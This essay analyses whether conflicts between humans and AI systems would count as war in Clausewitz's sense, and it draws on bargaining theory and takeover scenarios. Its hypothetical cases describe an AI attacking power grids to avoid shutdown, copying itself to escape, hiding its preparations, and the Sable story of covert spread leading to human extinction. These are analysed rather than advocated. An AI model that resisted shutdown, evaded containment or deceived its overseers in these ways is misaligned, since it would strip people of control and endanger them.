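GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, largely because it held back, but won three-quarters of the games with one. Payne suspects that it held back because human raters had rewarded answers that seemed helpful and harmless in training, though he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, training gave the model a preference for restraint that affected how it fought, which the raters presumably did not intend.

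### Enmity on one side only

An unfeeling AI would have no enmity, but a war against it could still have the enmity in Clausewitz's trinity if he meant the trinity to describe the war as a whole rather than each side in it. He presents its parts as tendencies of war and never says that both sides must have each one. On that reading, case 3 has plenty of enmity, because millions of people without electricity would feel it.

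If each side must have its own enmity, the AI may have none. Having none is different from having a little, because a human army that starts a war with little hatred will probably come to hate its enemy more as it fights. If fighting rouses no feeling in the AI, its enmity will stay at zero however long the war lasts. The trinity could then be present in the war as a whole, but Clausewitz's assumption that combat rouses feeling on both sides would be false. Anger might push governments towards harsher measures, but neither anger nor grief would affect what the AI did. A surprise attack would not frighten the AI, though it might lead the AI to revise its estimate of who was winning.

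A system built on a language model might imitate anger and retaliate beyond what its goal required. The effect on the war would be much the same whether or not the system felt anything. Clausewitz cared about passion largely because it affects how war is fought, so for his purposes the imitation might count as passion.

Compagnoni's claim that passion might be the one tendency to survive an AGI war depends on his idea of AI-fear. Without that fear, or an imitation of anger, the two AI systems in case 4 would bring violence but no hatred to their conflict. Clausewitz would have discarded a theory that ignored hatred, but such a theory would describe this conflict correctly.

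## Whether AI systems could form a political community

An AI system could have a purpose and a hostile intention without belonging to a community. But Clausewitz also held that war continues *Politik*, and he never explained at length what he meant by that. Some AI belligerents could fight a war that continues *Politik* if he meant any contest for power between groups, but hardly any could if he meant the policy of states.

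### The two meanings of Politik

Smith separates policy, the aims and ambitions of individual states, from politics, which he describes as the workings of human interaction on a large scale. If war continues policy, case 4 does not fit, because the two AI systems fighting over computing capacity have no state. That matters much less if war continues politics, though Smith's description would still exclude them because it covers only human interaction.

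Clausewitz's wording became less tied to the state over time. In an early manuscript he called war a continuation of the natural interest of states. Later he wrote *Staatspolitik* (state policy), and in the last version of *On War*, after 1827, simply *Politik*. In *The Mirage of Post-Clausewitzianism*, Milevski (2020) uses this history against four writers who thought that Clausewitz's theory no longer fit recent wars. Martin van Creveld and Mary Kaldor argued that he had described only wars between states. Keegan added that his idea of politics assumed a Western kind of rational calculation. Emile Simpson, whom Milevski considers the most sophisticated of the four, distinguished wars that create the military conditions for a political settlement from armed force that seeks political results directly. Milevski replies that all four attacked a caricature of Clausewitz. Militias and insurgents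 have politics too, so their wars can also be a continuation of politics.

Milevski also criticises Clausewitz's defenders for assuming that policy must be rational. Bassford, for example, defined policy as "rational action, undertaken by an individual or group which already has power" to use, maintain and extend that power. Milevski objects that real governments often want things other than material gain and settle for less than they could get, so a strict test of rationality would exclude much ordinary politics.

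By that test, if policy means the efficient pursuit of the largest gain, a machine that always looked for the best result, as Payne expected AI to do, would have a policy in a fuller sense than most governments do. Bassford's definition doesn't require a group, so the system in case 3, which already controls data centres and fights to keep them, might satisfy it alone. Milevski's looser notion of politics avoids this odd result, but he was defending Clausewitz against writers on human wars, so he had no reason to ask whether the participants must be human.

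Wille (2020), in *Politik und ihre Grenzen in Clausewitz’ Denken über den Krieg*, offers a wider definition of politics. Since war differs from other politics only in its means, he removes the violence from Clausewitz's general account of war and treats what remains as politics, in which two or more actors try to realise wills that cannot be fully reconciled. He finds support in Book II, where Clausewitz calls war a conflict of human interests settled by bloodshed. Wille adds that the theory does not specify those interests, because the actors set their own purposes.

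If the word "human" is removed, Wille's definition covers cases 3 and 4. It would cover the chemical works in case 5 only once the residents tried to stop the plant and the system began to resist them.

However, the definition may be too wide to be useful. Two drivers who want the same parking space also have wills that cannot be fully reconciled. If that is politics, then the claim that war continues politics is nearly a tautology, because war is a violent clash of wills. The definition also leaves out the work a community has to do to wage war, such as agreeing on a purpose, getting its members to contribute, and persuading them to stop when it makes peace. Clausewitz's own history of war suggests that this work greatly affects how communities fight.

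### From the Tartars to the French Revolution

In Book VIII, chapter 3B, Clausewitz surveys the communities that have waged war and finds that they used different means and pursued different aims.

| Community | Who fought | What they usually fought for |
|---|---|---|
| Tartars | The whole nation, marching with wives and children | New land, by subduing or expelling whoever lived there |
| Ancient republics, apart from Rome | Small armies that excluded most of the populace | Plunder, and a few towns to give them influence |
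| Feudal monarchies | Vassals who served for a short time | Punishing an enemy before going home |
| Medieval trading cities | Hired captains called condottieri | Limited results, often through sham fights |
| Eighteenth-century kings | Standing armies paid from the treasury | A province or fortress to use in negotiations |
| Revolutionary France and, later, its enemies | The nation as a whole | The overthrow of the enemy |

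The Tartars on this list had no state in the modern sense. English translations of the chapter differ in how they describe its subject. Graham's refers to the relations of "States", while the one quoted in *Carl von Clausewitz, On War, Book VIII, Chapter 3B*, a post on the Chicago Boyz blog, has "states and societies". Wille cites the survey against van Creveld, who claimed that Clausewitz never considered war by political organisations other than states.

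Clausewitz's loosest examples of a political community are medieval. He describes a state of that period as "an agglomeration of loosely connected forces" rather than a real unity, and says we cannot treat it as an intelligent being acting by simple logical rules. He still calls its campaigns wars. This qualifies his description of policy as the intelligence of the personified state, because a community could evidently go to war before it had any such intelligence. It could also go to war without much participation by its people. In the eighteenth century, he writes, the people counted for nothing directly, and cabinets behaved like the owners of large estates whose tenants had little interest in whether the estate grew.

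So Clausewitz required neither a unified government nor a people who cared about the war. But every community in the survey consists of human beings living under some common authority, however weak. He also gave less credit to the irregular fighters of his own day. Smith points out that he knew the Spanish guerrillas well and lectured on small-war tactics, but never considered that insurgents might wage a war alone. He thought the regular armies of England and France had mainly decided Spain's fate.

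Smith suggests that Clausewitz would not have used the word "war" for violence by fighters who chose essentially civilian targets, made small attacks outside any wider campaign, lacked central control, and had no prospect of success. Smith believes that the law of armed conflict, which has its own tests for an organised armed group, stops applying at about the same point.

Case 3 meets Smith's conditions only in part. The power grids are largely civilian targets, but the attacks form a campaign, they might succeed, and a single system directs all of them. The conditions distinguish organised violence from crime, and a lone machine can be very well organised. The AI therefore meets the condition of central control better than most rebel armies do, even though it has no community behind it.

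### How AI systems might organise

Goldstein considers the objection that AI systems could not threaten humanity without a government to coordinate them, and replies that they might form one, which could grow out of smaller kinds of cooperation.

An AI political community could begin with strikes by AI workers against the companies that employ them. The systems might then pool resources for a shared benefit, such as research on AI capabilities, and adopt voting rules for joint decisions. Next they could raise money for a police force to protect them from rogue humans and rogue AIs. If that force grew until it could resist a small state, the systems could use it to tax AIs. Goldstein thinks digital technology would help at each stage, with online polls for voting, cryptocurrency for pooling money, and cyberattacks for punishing members who refused to comply. Alternatively, a very large corporation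 run by AI systems might gain similar power.

Each stage needs more commitment than the one before. A system would benefit from the shared research even if it contributed nothing, so members would be tempted to leave the contributions to others. Compulsory taxes solve that problem, but collecting them requires a police force, which somebody has to fund before there is any tax revenue. Human states faced the same difficulty and often solved it by conquest. AI systems could develop as Goldstein describes, but he gives no evidence that they have started to. A strike also requires systems that want something their employers won't give them and can jointly refuse to work until they get it.

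Goldstein also replies that war does not require an AI government. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems could fight one from inside existing states. He imagines AI systems with few rights, perhaps enslaved, living under human governments and relating to humans much as one ethnic group relates to another in the same country. They might fight as guerrillas, with little coordination between systems. A weak state would be especially vulnerable, and if the AI systems won there, they could form a state able to fight later wars with other states.

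The Haitian Revolution, which began as a slave uprising in 1791 and ended with an independent country in 1804, is a human precedent for a community becoming a state by fighting. But even rebels without a government usually have commanders, supplies, and some way of deciding when to stop. Goldstein accepts that AI guerrillas would need to act together enough to disrupt human government. If a thousand systems each sabotaged their own employer for their own reasons, the damage might be enormous, but it would be closer to a crime wave than to a civil war. Goldstein's argument shows that AI belligerents could do without a government, but it does not show that they could do without organisation.

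A further doubt is that AI systems using human institutions, as Goldstein's would, could be thoroughly political and still never fight what Clausewitz would call a war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, distinguishes traditional war from subversion. It describes war as a clash between organisations in an ungoverned world, and subversion as infiltrating and manipulating a society from within, through institutions that both sides share. The article is about people using AI, but the distinction also applies to AI systems that depend on human banks, networks and electricity. Such systems would have good reason to corrupt those institutions rather than destroy them.

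### One agent, many copies, or a union

Goldstein means his analysis to cover a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical, less powerful agents, and a union of different systems. He says the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game they are playing. The agents' structure matters more for Clausewitz's theory, because politics inside a belligerent affects how it fights.

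A single agent has no internal politics, but it could still engage in politics with others. The system in case 3 could make threats, offer terms, or look for human allies. It has no community, however, so Clausewitz's remark that a political motive starts every war of a community does not cover it.

Clausewitz's explanation of why wars stay limited suggests that a single AI agent could come closer than any government to the unrestrained war of pure theory. In Book VIII of *On War*, he compares most wars to two charged bodies that discharge in small shocks because something between them does not conduct. The state itself is part of that barrier. Even if the person who decided on war never lost sight of the aim, he writes, others in the state might, and overcoming their inertia takes a force that is seldom fully available. A single agent would have no ministers to persuade and no tired regiments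 to push forward.

Clausewitz says that the cabinets of the eighteenth century had become completely unified, yet they fought cautiously because a king who lost his army could not get another. An AI that could not replace its data centres might be just as cautious, but one that could copy itself to new machines within an hour would have much less reason to hold back.

Whether a swarm of identical copies could form a political community depends largely on what their shared goal refers to. Suppose every copy wants a certain theorem proved and doesn't care which of them proves it. They may disagree about method, especially if they have seen different evidence, but none loses anything when another turns out to be right. Herberg-Rothe (2009) cites the historian Peter Paret's view that readiness to fight and readiness to compromise lie at the core of politics. These copies would have nothing to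 fight each other over and no interests to trade. Their discussions would be more like a planning staff's than a parliament's, although people who share a goal can also quarrel bitterly about means when they don't trust each other's judgement.

If each copy of an AI system wants to keep itself running, even identical copies become rivals when a server has room for only one of them. Kant mocked agreement of this kind, in which both sides want the same thing, by recalling Francis I's supposed remark about Charles V that he too wanted what his brother Charles wanted, namely Milan. The copies would need rules for sharing machines and a way to enforce them, so they would have politics among themselves despite having the same code. Copies that began with an impersonal goal could also come to need such rules if separate training or experience gave them different aims.

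A union of different systems is the best candidate for a political community. Its members would want different things and would have to bargain over what to fight for, who bears the losses, and when to accept terms. It might resemble the feudal monarchies, which Clausewitz says were held together partly by legal obligation and partly by voluntary contract. It could also break up as alliances do, since Clausewitz observes that a great state's smaller allies usually desert it soon after a conqueror defeats it. A government facing such a union could try to make a separate peace with some of the members. That would be pointless against copies that all wanted the same theorem proved, since no copy would have a private interest to satisfy.

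### Chimpanzees and ants

Comparison with animals that fight in groups makes it easier to assess the claim that only humans can have politics. In *Lethal Intergroup Aggression Leads to Territorial Expansion in Wild Chimpanzees* (2010), John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler described ten years of observations at Ngogo in Uganda, where male chimpanzees patrolled the edges of their territory and attacked neighbours. They reported 18 witnessed killings and three inferred ones. The chimpanzees then moved into land where many of the attacks had taken place, and enlarged their territory by about 22%.

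Some chimpanzee groups have gained territory through organised violence. Chimpanzees also compete for power within their groups, and *Chimpanzee Politics* (Frans de Waal, 1982) describes males forming and abandoning coalitions over rank. But as far as anyone knows, one group cannot tell another what it wants or offer to stop fighting in return for land. The neighbours can stay away, which gives the attackers the land they would have demanded, but the two groups cannot negotiate peace.

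Bert Hölldobler's *Tournaments and Slavery in a Desert Ant* (1976) describes honeypot ants from rival colonies meeting by the hundred in ritual displays, with few injuries. When one colony was much stronger, the tournament soon ended and the stronger colony raided the weaker one, killing or driving off its queen and carrying away its young. The tournaments look like the "algebraic action" that Clausewitz thought impossible among people, in which each side compares strengths instead of fighting. But evolution fixed what the ants compete for, so they cannot change their aims or negotiate to share a feeding ground.

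If chimpanzees and ants fall short of politics between communities, it is because they cannot state a demand, revise a purpose, or agree on terms, not simply because of their species. AI systems that negotiate can already do some of these things, as Cicero did in the game *Diplomacy*. Unlike chimpanzees, though, they may not belong to a group whose members grow up together and suffer when it loses. Clausewitz would have considered that important, since he thought a nation's energy in war came largely from its people. But he did not think war impossible without popular involvement, since he recognized that eighteenth-century cabinets fought wars in which their subjects took little interest.

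### AI in the balance of power

In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, November 2024), former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie considered AI systems as powers in their own right. They expected countries to keep some stability, based on shared norms, as long as the major actors remained human, even if AI advised them. But if AI became "a practically independent political, diplomatic, and military set of entities", they wrote, an unfamiliar imbalance would replace the old balance of power.

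This forecast is conditional, and the passage does not explain how AI would become independent or what would make its entities political. A new power also does not necessarily destroy a balance of power. Europe's balance survived Prussia's rise from a small state to a great monarchy under Frederick the Great, and Clausewitz credits that balance with limiting even Frederick to moderate results.

Chapter 3B suggests why AI might be harder to absorb. Clausewitz says that proximity, family connections and personal friendship once helped to prevent any single state from suddenly becoming great, and that refined diplomacy later served the same purpose. Eighteenth-century governments could also estimate each other's treasuries, credit and armies, and none could greatly enlarge its forces at the outbreak of a war. They felt fairly safe from complete conquest, so they could pursue modest aims. AI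 entities might learn diplomacy, but they would have no dynastic marriages, and their strength could grow quickly in ways that outsiders could not measure. Clausewitz saw something similar in 1793, when revolutionary France put a whole nation into the field, with a force nobody had imagined, and the old limits on war no longer held.

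## What separates war from extermination, pest control and disaster

Clausewitz's definition also requires force and resistance. An AI might kill a great many people without meeting resistance, because people who are poisoned without warning do not fight back. People might also delete an AI without fighting a war against it.

### Living forces

In the translation Smith quotes, war is "always the collision of two living forces". Clausewitz's reasoning requires only that each side can do more than endure an attack. Software can do this, although a literal reading of the phrase would exclude any war with or between AI systems because software is not alive. His German also suggests that the phrase is a metaphor from mechanics. *Lebendige Kraft*, "living force", was physicists' name for a forerunner of kinetic energy, and *Stoss*, the word for "collision", also describes the impact of one body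 on another. Clausewitz took "friction" and "centre of gravity" from mechanics too.

In Book II, Clausewitz distinguishes war from the mechanical and fine arts by what it acts on. The mechanical arts work on inanimate matter, he writes, and the fine arts work on human minds and feelings, which are living but "passive and yielding". War is directed against something that is living and also reacts. This reaction upsets fixed rules of war, whatever the opponent is made of.

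Reaction comes in degrees, however. A thermostat turns up the heating when someone opens a window, regardless of who opened it or why. Bacteria are alive and evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they don't anticipate the next drug. The reaction that matters in war comes from an opponent who tries to predict what you will do and prevent it. "Living" is best read as having this ability, which the AI systems in cases 3 and 4 have.

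Case 3 differs from a disaster in that each side acts against the other's plans. The system expects governments to try to shut it down and attacks power grids to stop them. Human resistance alone would not make this a war. People resist hurricanes with sea walls and evacuations, but a hurricane does not change course in response. Similarly, if a software fault made the system disable one grid after another, without reacting when engineers restored them, the engineers would only be repairing a fault, however hard they worked.

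### Why war begins with the defender

Clausewitz argues in Book VI that war begins with the defender. The attacker wants to take possession of something and would gladly do so without fighting. An invader who brings an army in case he needs it has not yet, strictly speaking, committed an act of war. The defender commits the first one when he gathers his forces and arranges them to fight. German troops occupied Austria in March 1938 without armed resistance, and historians do not usually call the occupation a war.

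An AI could also gain a great deal without war. Suppose a system rented computers, hired people and won contracts until several governments could not function without it. This might be alarming, but war would begin only when somebody tried to stop the system by force. Clausewitz is explaining where the concept of war comes from, not blaming the defender.

It is less clear who the defender is in case 3. The system strikes first, but only to keep its ability to run. The governments want to take that ability away, although they would say they were recovering control of their own property. Clausewitz thought a defender could prepare to fight before knowing anything about the attacker's plans. If the system prepared to attack the grids as soon as it foresaw a shutdown, then on his account those preparations would be the first act of war, before it cut any power. Copying itself to other data centres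 would not count as an act of war, because that is a way of escaping, and a defender has to be ready to use force.

### Compelling and removing

Force can get someone out of the way without changing his mind. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking what you want by brute force from hurting or threatening someone until he gives it to you. The second method works only if the victim can avoid further harm by complying. A useful test is therefore whether the victim could do anything, short of dying, that would make the attacker stop.

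Clausewitz expected wars to end in compliance. He writes in Book I that even after the enemy's forces are destroyed and his country is occupied, a war is not over until his will is broken too, so that his government signs a peace or his people submit. But he also counted the migrations of the Tartars as wars, and the Tartars sometimes expelled the inhabitants of the land they took. He evidently thought that an attempt to remove people was still war if they fought back.

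Rome's last war with Carthage shifted from compelling an enemy to destroying it. In 149 BC the Romans demanded hostages and then weapons, and the Carthaginians handed over both. The Romans next ordered them to abandon their city and settle about ten miles from the sea. The Carthaginians refused, made new weapons and held out until 146, when the Romans destroyed the city and enslaved the survivors. Rome had already disarmed its enemy, which Clausewitz calls the aim of all warfare in theory, before most of the fighting began. The Carthaginians could still have met the demand to leave, though they would have suffered terribly, so Rome was trying to compel them until quite late in the war.

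The Emu War of 1932 involved soldiers and machine guns but otherwise had little in common with a war. Wheat farmers in Western Australia asked for help against about 20,000 emus that were eating and trampling their crops. The government sent Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The birds scattered into small groups and were hard to hit. By December Meredith claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds, and the ratio of exactly ten rounds per kill makes those figures suspect. The campaign ended with many emus left.

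The emus were alive and reacted to the soldiers, and newspapers described their tactics. But the birds ran away and did not use force against the army, so they were not defenders in Clausewitz's sense. It is harder to say whether the soldiers were trying to compel them. Frightening a bird off a field changes its behaviour, and the farmers would have been satisfied if the emus had left. But nobody could tell the emus that the shooting would stop if they kept away from the wheat. The government later paid farmers a bounty for dead emus, a method normally used against pests rather than enemy armies.

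Genocide can fail Schelling's test even when the victims understand their attackers. In the spring of 1943, about 700 Jewish fighters in the Warsaw ghetto resisted the German forces sent to deport the remaining inhabitants to their deaths, and the fighting lasted almost a month. The killing of unarmed people before the uprising was not war in Clausewitz's sense, because no concession could have saved the victims. During the uprising two forces fought each other, but the German purpose did not change, so surrender still offered the fighters nothing. The uprising might also not count as war under Smith's conditions, because the fighters had almost no prospect of success, but this seems a poor reason to exclude it.

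Clausewitz argues that enemies yield when their situation is more oppressive than the sacrifice demanded of them. That condition cannot be met when the attacker demands their deaths, because no situation is more oppressive than that, so further pressure gives them no reason to stop fighting.

The uprising in the Vendée, in western France, could end in a settlement because the rebels, though they had no state, wanted things the revolutionary government could grant. Lightly armed peasants fought the government from 1793, and Smith notes that Clausewitz knew of the revolt. Early in 1794 republican columns burned villages and killed large numbers of civilians, which looked much more like removing people than compelling them. A year later the government made peace with some of the rebel leaders, allowing freedom of worship and exempting the region from conscription. Both sides later returned to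 fighting, so a settlement may not last even where one is possible.

The same distinctions apply to an AI that kills people. In case 5 the deaths are a by-product, and the chemical works would run the same way if nobody lived nearby. A different system might kill the people living around a reservoir to clear the land for a power station, in which case their absence would serve its goal. If it were willing to let them leave, it could threaten them and stop once they had gone. If it found killing them easier than explaining its demands, they would be in much the same position as the emus, except that they would know what was happening.

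Either situation could become a war if people fought back and the system responded to them as opponents. Suppose residents cut the power line to the chemical works. If the system sent for a repair crew, as it would after a storm, it would still be causing a disaster. If it worked out who had cut the line and hired armed guards to stop them, it would have an enemy, even though its goal was still to produce chemicals, not to harm anybody.

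### Shutting an AI down

People who shut down an AI are sometimes compelling an opponent or removing an obstacle, but most shutdowns are neither, because the system does nothing to prevent them. If an operator stops a program and another program automatically restarts it, the operator has met resistance only in the sense that a thermostat resists a change in temperature.

In case 3, officials would be trying to compel the system if they demanded that it hand back the data centres and accept monitoring, because it could comply and continue to exist. If they would accept only the deletion of every copy, it could do nothing to satisfy them, and their campaign would have the structure of an extermination. This comparison suggests that a system that acts to keep itself running would have as little reason to surrender as people whose enemy intends to kill them. It does not settle whether deletion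 would be wrong, since governments wiped out smallpox without wronging the virus.

Clausewitz's usual way of compelling an enemy is to disarm him, which is also difficult to do to software. A soldier can give up his rifle, but an AI's main weapons are its own skills, which it cannot hand over, and its access to passwords, money, networks and machines, which governments can try to take away. A stored copy would keep all the skills and could return to full strength as soon as someone loaded it onto enough computers, whereas a beaten army has to recruit and train again. Even after disarming such a system, governments might therefore be unsure that they had succeeded.

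Governments could contain a large AI system without finding every hidden copy of its files if they controlled the hardware. Such a system can do little without specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and data centres are hard to hide. An occupying army can similarly tolerate some hidden rifles if it controls the ammunition. This would work less well if the system could run on ordinary computers, or if one government gave it shelter.

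### Whether code can be force

The attacks on power grids in case 3 consist of instructions sent over a network, so it is doubtful whether they are violent enough to count as war for Clausewitz. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid takes three tests for an act of war from Clausewitz. The act must be violent, which for Rid means that it could kill someone. It must be instrumental, meaning that the attacker uses violence to make the enemy accept its will. It must also be political, which requires the attacker to eventually reveal its intention and identity.

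Rid knew of no cyberattack that clearly met all three conditions. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are all much older than computers. For example, he considered Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, to be sabotage because it injured nobody and its makers kept quiet.

The system in case 3 passes the second test because it cuts off electricity to change what governments do. To pass the third, it would need political goals and would have to make its demand openly, since governments can hardly leave it running in return for an end to the blackouts unless they know it is responsible. If it hid its role in the blackouts and only wanted to weaken the people who might shut it down, Rid could call the attacks sabotage.

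Whether an attack on a power grid counts as violence depends on how long the power stays off. In December 2015 attackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored the supply within hours and no deaths are known. Several winter weeks without electricity would probably kill people in hospitals and unheated homes. Rid emphasised that code can hurt people only indirectly, by acting on some other machine. That makes violence harder to achieve with code, but killing indirectly can still be an act of war, as when a besieging army cuts off a city's food.

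John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) that Rid had conflated force, violence and lethality. Stone argued that an act of war can break things without killing people. An air raid that wrecked an empty factory would surely be an act of war, so a cyberattack that wrecked the same factory might be one too. Gary McGraw, a computer security specialist, similarly held that an attack must have physical effects to count as war but need not kill anyone, and he thought Stuxnet had met this condition.

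Clausewitz's words favour Rid, because Clausewitz thought that only bloodshed distinguished war from other conflicts of interest. Stone's argument is still right about single attacks, because an army that bombs an empty factory is normally fighting a war in which people also die. It is less convincing about a whole conflict in which nobody is ever at risk, such as case 4, where two AI systems could sabotage each other's machines for years without hurting anyone. Stone could call this war if the systems destroyed equipment. If they only erased each other's files, even he and McGraw would struggle to identify the physical damage that their arguments require.

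Compagnoni adds that humans and AGIs might disagree about which acts are violent and how serious they are. An engineer might regard deleting a copy of a system as routine maintenance, while the system might treat it as an attack. Such a disagreement could start a conflict, whatever the correct definition of violence is.

Lucas Kello made a different objection in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013). He argued that a focus on physical violence leads scholars to underestimate attacks that do severe economic and social harm. That is a good reason to study such attacks, and governments would certainly need to respond to an AI that paralysed banks without damaging any equipment. But severe harm does not always involve force, and if every severe harm counted as war, the word would no longer distinguish an invasion from a financial crash. Lawyers use separate tests to decide whether a cyberattack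 is an "armed attack".

None of this affects an AI that uses physical weapons. If the system in case 3 sent drones to destroy power stations or released a disease, that would count as force even without Stone's argument.

### When one side is too strong to have an enemy

Compagnoni argues that AGIs "will not have wars with us", just as we do not wage wars on apes or cats. He bases this more on people's difficulty in understanding a superintelligence than on its strength. He thinks war takes place between organised groups that share an understanding of reality, and that people might be unable to follow a superintelligence's aims or methods.

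The comparison with cats is weak here because an AI trained on human writing could explain its demands to us, whereas we cannot explain ours to a cat. In case 3, governments could understand that the system wanted them to leave it on without understanding why it valued running or how it had entered the control rooms. They could also threaten it, which a cat cannot do to its owner. Compagnoni himself says that AGIs might take an interest in human wars if they saw those wars as threats.

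Goldstein excludes vastly more powerful systems because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. This leaves a wide "middle" of systems that could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or bioterrorism but would still face difficult choices about how to deal with people. Yet his list of possible belligerents includes a single superintelligent agent acting alone. Including it is consistent with the exclusion only if a system could be far more intelligent than any person and still have roughly human-level power, perhaps because it controlled few computers and no factories. That is a reasonable picture of such a system's early days, but it fits awkwardly with his definition, which measures human-level power by the range of a system's abilities rather than by what it controls.

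Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a superintelligence would not stay in that position for long. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that humanity would lose to it. They do not claim to know how, just as a beginner cannot predict which moves a chess program will use to beat him. They expect it to use technology that people would not understand even while watching it work, as the Aztecs could not have guessed what a Spanish gun would do by looking at it.

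Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, which secretly spreads to other computers, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. People turn to AI for treatments and so give Sable more computing power. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and what it does with the planet kills them. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible route to extinction and expect the real one to be stranger.

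They think a superintelligence could kill people without hating them. It might use the resources people need to live, and the deaths would be a by-product, as in case 5. It might also want to stop humans from building a second superintelligence that could compete with it. In that case it would regard humans as possible opponents, even if they never had a chance to oppose it.

The people in the Sable story are fighting a disease and do not know they have an enemy. Nobody is therefore defending against Sable in Clausewitz's sense, and what happens to them is closer to a poisoning than to a war. If investigators discovered Sable early and governments began to seize its computers, a war could start even if Sable's goals stayed the same.

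An AI would stop being humanity's adversary once it was so strong that nothing people could do would change its best plan. Being certain to win would not be enough, because people have fought many hopeless wars. An AI that has to hide its preparations is not yet that strong, because discovery would still put it at a disadvantage. By this standard, Sable starts out as an adversary, although only Sable knows it, and stops being one when it could announce its plans to the whole world without losing anything.

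People disagree about whether an AI could reach that point, and how soon, partly because they disagree about how quickly intelligence produces power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find ways around almost any shortage of resources. A sceptic can reply that testing a virus or building a factory takes time however clever the designer is, and that an AI would at first depend on people for electricity and chips. Humans are far more intelligent than rats but have failed to get rid of them, partly because doing so would take more effort than it was worth. This is only mildly reassuring, because people, unlike rats, could build a rival to the AI, which might give it a stronger reason to exterminate them than humans have to exterminate rats.

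The length of Goldstein's middle is also in dispute. If AI systems went from weaker than humanity to overwhelmingly stronger in a few months, there might be no time for anything like a war. If the change took decades, governments and AI systems could be adversaries for a generation. Governments could also use other AI systems during that time. An AI system that could ignore any unaided human army might still have to take account of an army supported by AI systems of similar ability, provided that those systems continued to support it.

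## War between humans and AI as failed bargaining

If neither side is strong enough to ignore the other, humans and an AI would both lose something in a war, so both have a reason to make a deal. Goldstein's July 2025 article in *AI and Society* is the fullest attempt to extend an existing theory of war to this situation, case 3. He asks why an AI and humanity would fight if an agreement could spare them both the damage.

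In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon observed that historians often find that leaders had reason to think they would gain more from a war than they would lose. He thought this explained too little, because the two sides could have agreed to the war's likely outcome without fighting and avoided the losses. In his bargaining model, war between states is a failure to reach or keep a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. In 2025, Lake and Wan, political scientists at the University of California, San Diego, wrote that the model had displaced the older theory in widely used textbooks.

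### The bargaining range

Suppose an AI system and a group of governments both want a stock of computing capacity worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins the stock with probability *p*, but the war destroys a share *d* of it. The expected value of war is therefore *p*(1 − *d*) for the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) for the governments.

The AI will therefore accept any share from *p*(1 − *d*) upward. The governments will agree to anything that leaves them at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so the most they will concede is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The difference between the two limits is *d*. In other words, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war is exactly as wide as the share of the pot that war would destroy. (The preprint of Goldstein's article prints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what the governments expect from fighting, not the most they would concede.)

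If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.4 of the pot from war, and both would prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.64 and 0.84 but stays the same width. A stronger side can demand more, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

Robert Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that stakes that seem impossible to share are not a separate cause of war. Two evenly matched opponents could toss a coin for the prize instead of fighting, but the loser of the toss would have no reason to hand the prize over. In case 3, the AI wants governments to leave it running. Although a system is either on or off, governments could also let the AI run on fewer machines, or for part of the day, if they trusted it to keep to those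 terms.

Goldstein assumes both sides pursue their goals rationally, and calls this a worst-case analysis because it shows how war could start even if neither side blundered. He thinks poor information, shifts in power, and a shortage of obvious stopping points would be unusually strong causes of war between humans and AI.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while the governments put the AI's chance at 0.4. War would still destroy a fifth of the pot. The AI expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot from fighting, so it demands at least that much. The governments expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so they concede at most 0.52. At least one side has misjudged the odds, but no share satisfies both, so they go to war.

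With these costs, a deal is impossible if the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds the governments' estimate of that chance by more than 0.25. In general the limit is *d*/(1 − *d*), so the two sides can disagree more and still reach a deal when war would be more destructive. If war would destroy half the pot, two sides that were each certain of victory could still agree to split it evenly. Disagreement also doesn't prevent a deal if each side overrates the other, since both then ask for less.

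Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of a war between humans and AI would be hard to predict. Nobody has fought one before. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of victory, and weapons designed to kill people may not work against software. The two sides might fight over information or parts of the internet instead of territory, and the AI might make decisions in nanoseconds. AI systems also tend to behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those they were trained in.

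All this would leave both sides uncertain, but uncertainty alone does not cause war, because two sides that know little may still agree on who is likely to win. Goldstein suggests several reasons why humans and AIs might disagree. An AI may analyse evidence differently from people and so reach different estimates. Each side also has an incentive to bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody knows what AI systems can do. Finally, he expects many people to be overconfident. Someone who believes that AI can never be more than a docile servant may see no one to bargain with, and will in effect treat human victory as certain.

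Overconfidence of that kind would be very dangerous. Governments certain of victory would concede at most 0.2 of the pot, and any AI that gave itself more than a one-in-four chance of winning would rather fight. But people who think a superintelligence would be unbeatable may make the opposite mistake, overrating a merely capable AI and conceding more than they need to. An AI trained on human writing might also judge evidence much as people do. Goldstein shows that large disagreements are possible, but it is less clear that they would be the kind that causes wars.

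### A rival that grows stronger

Two well-informed opponents may still fight if one of them is gaining power. Suppose the AI and the governments face each other twice, now and some years later, with a pot worth 1 at stake each time. The governments would win a war now with probability 0.9, but a later one with probability only 0.1. The winner of a war now keeps both pots, minus the fifth that the war destroys.

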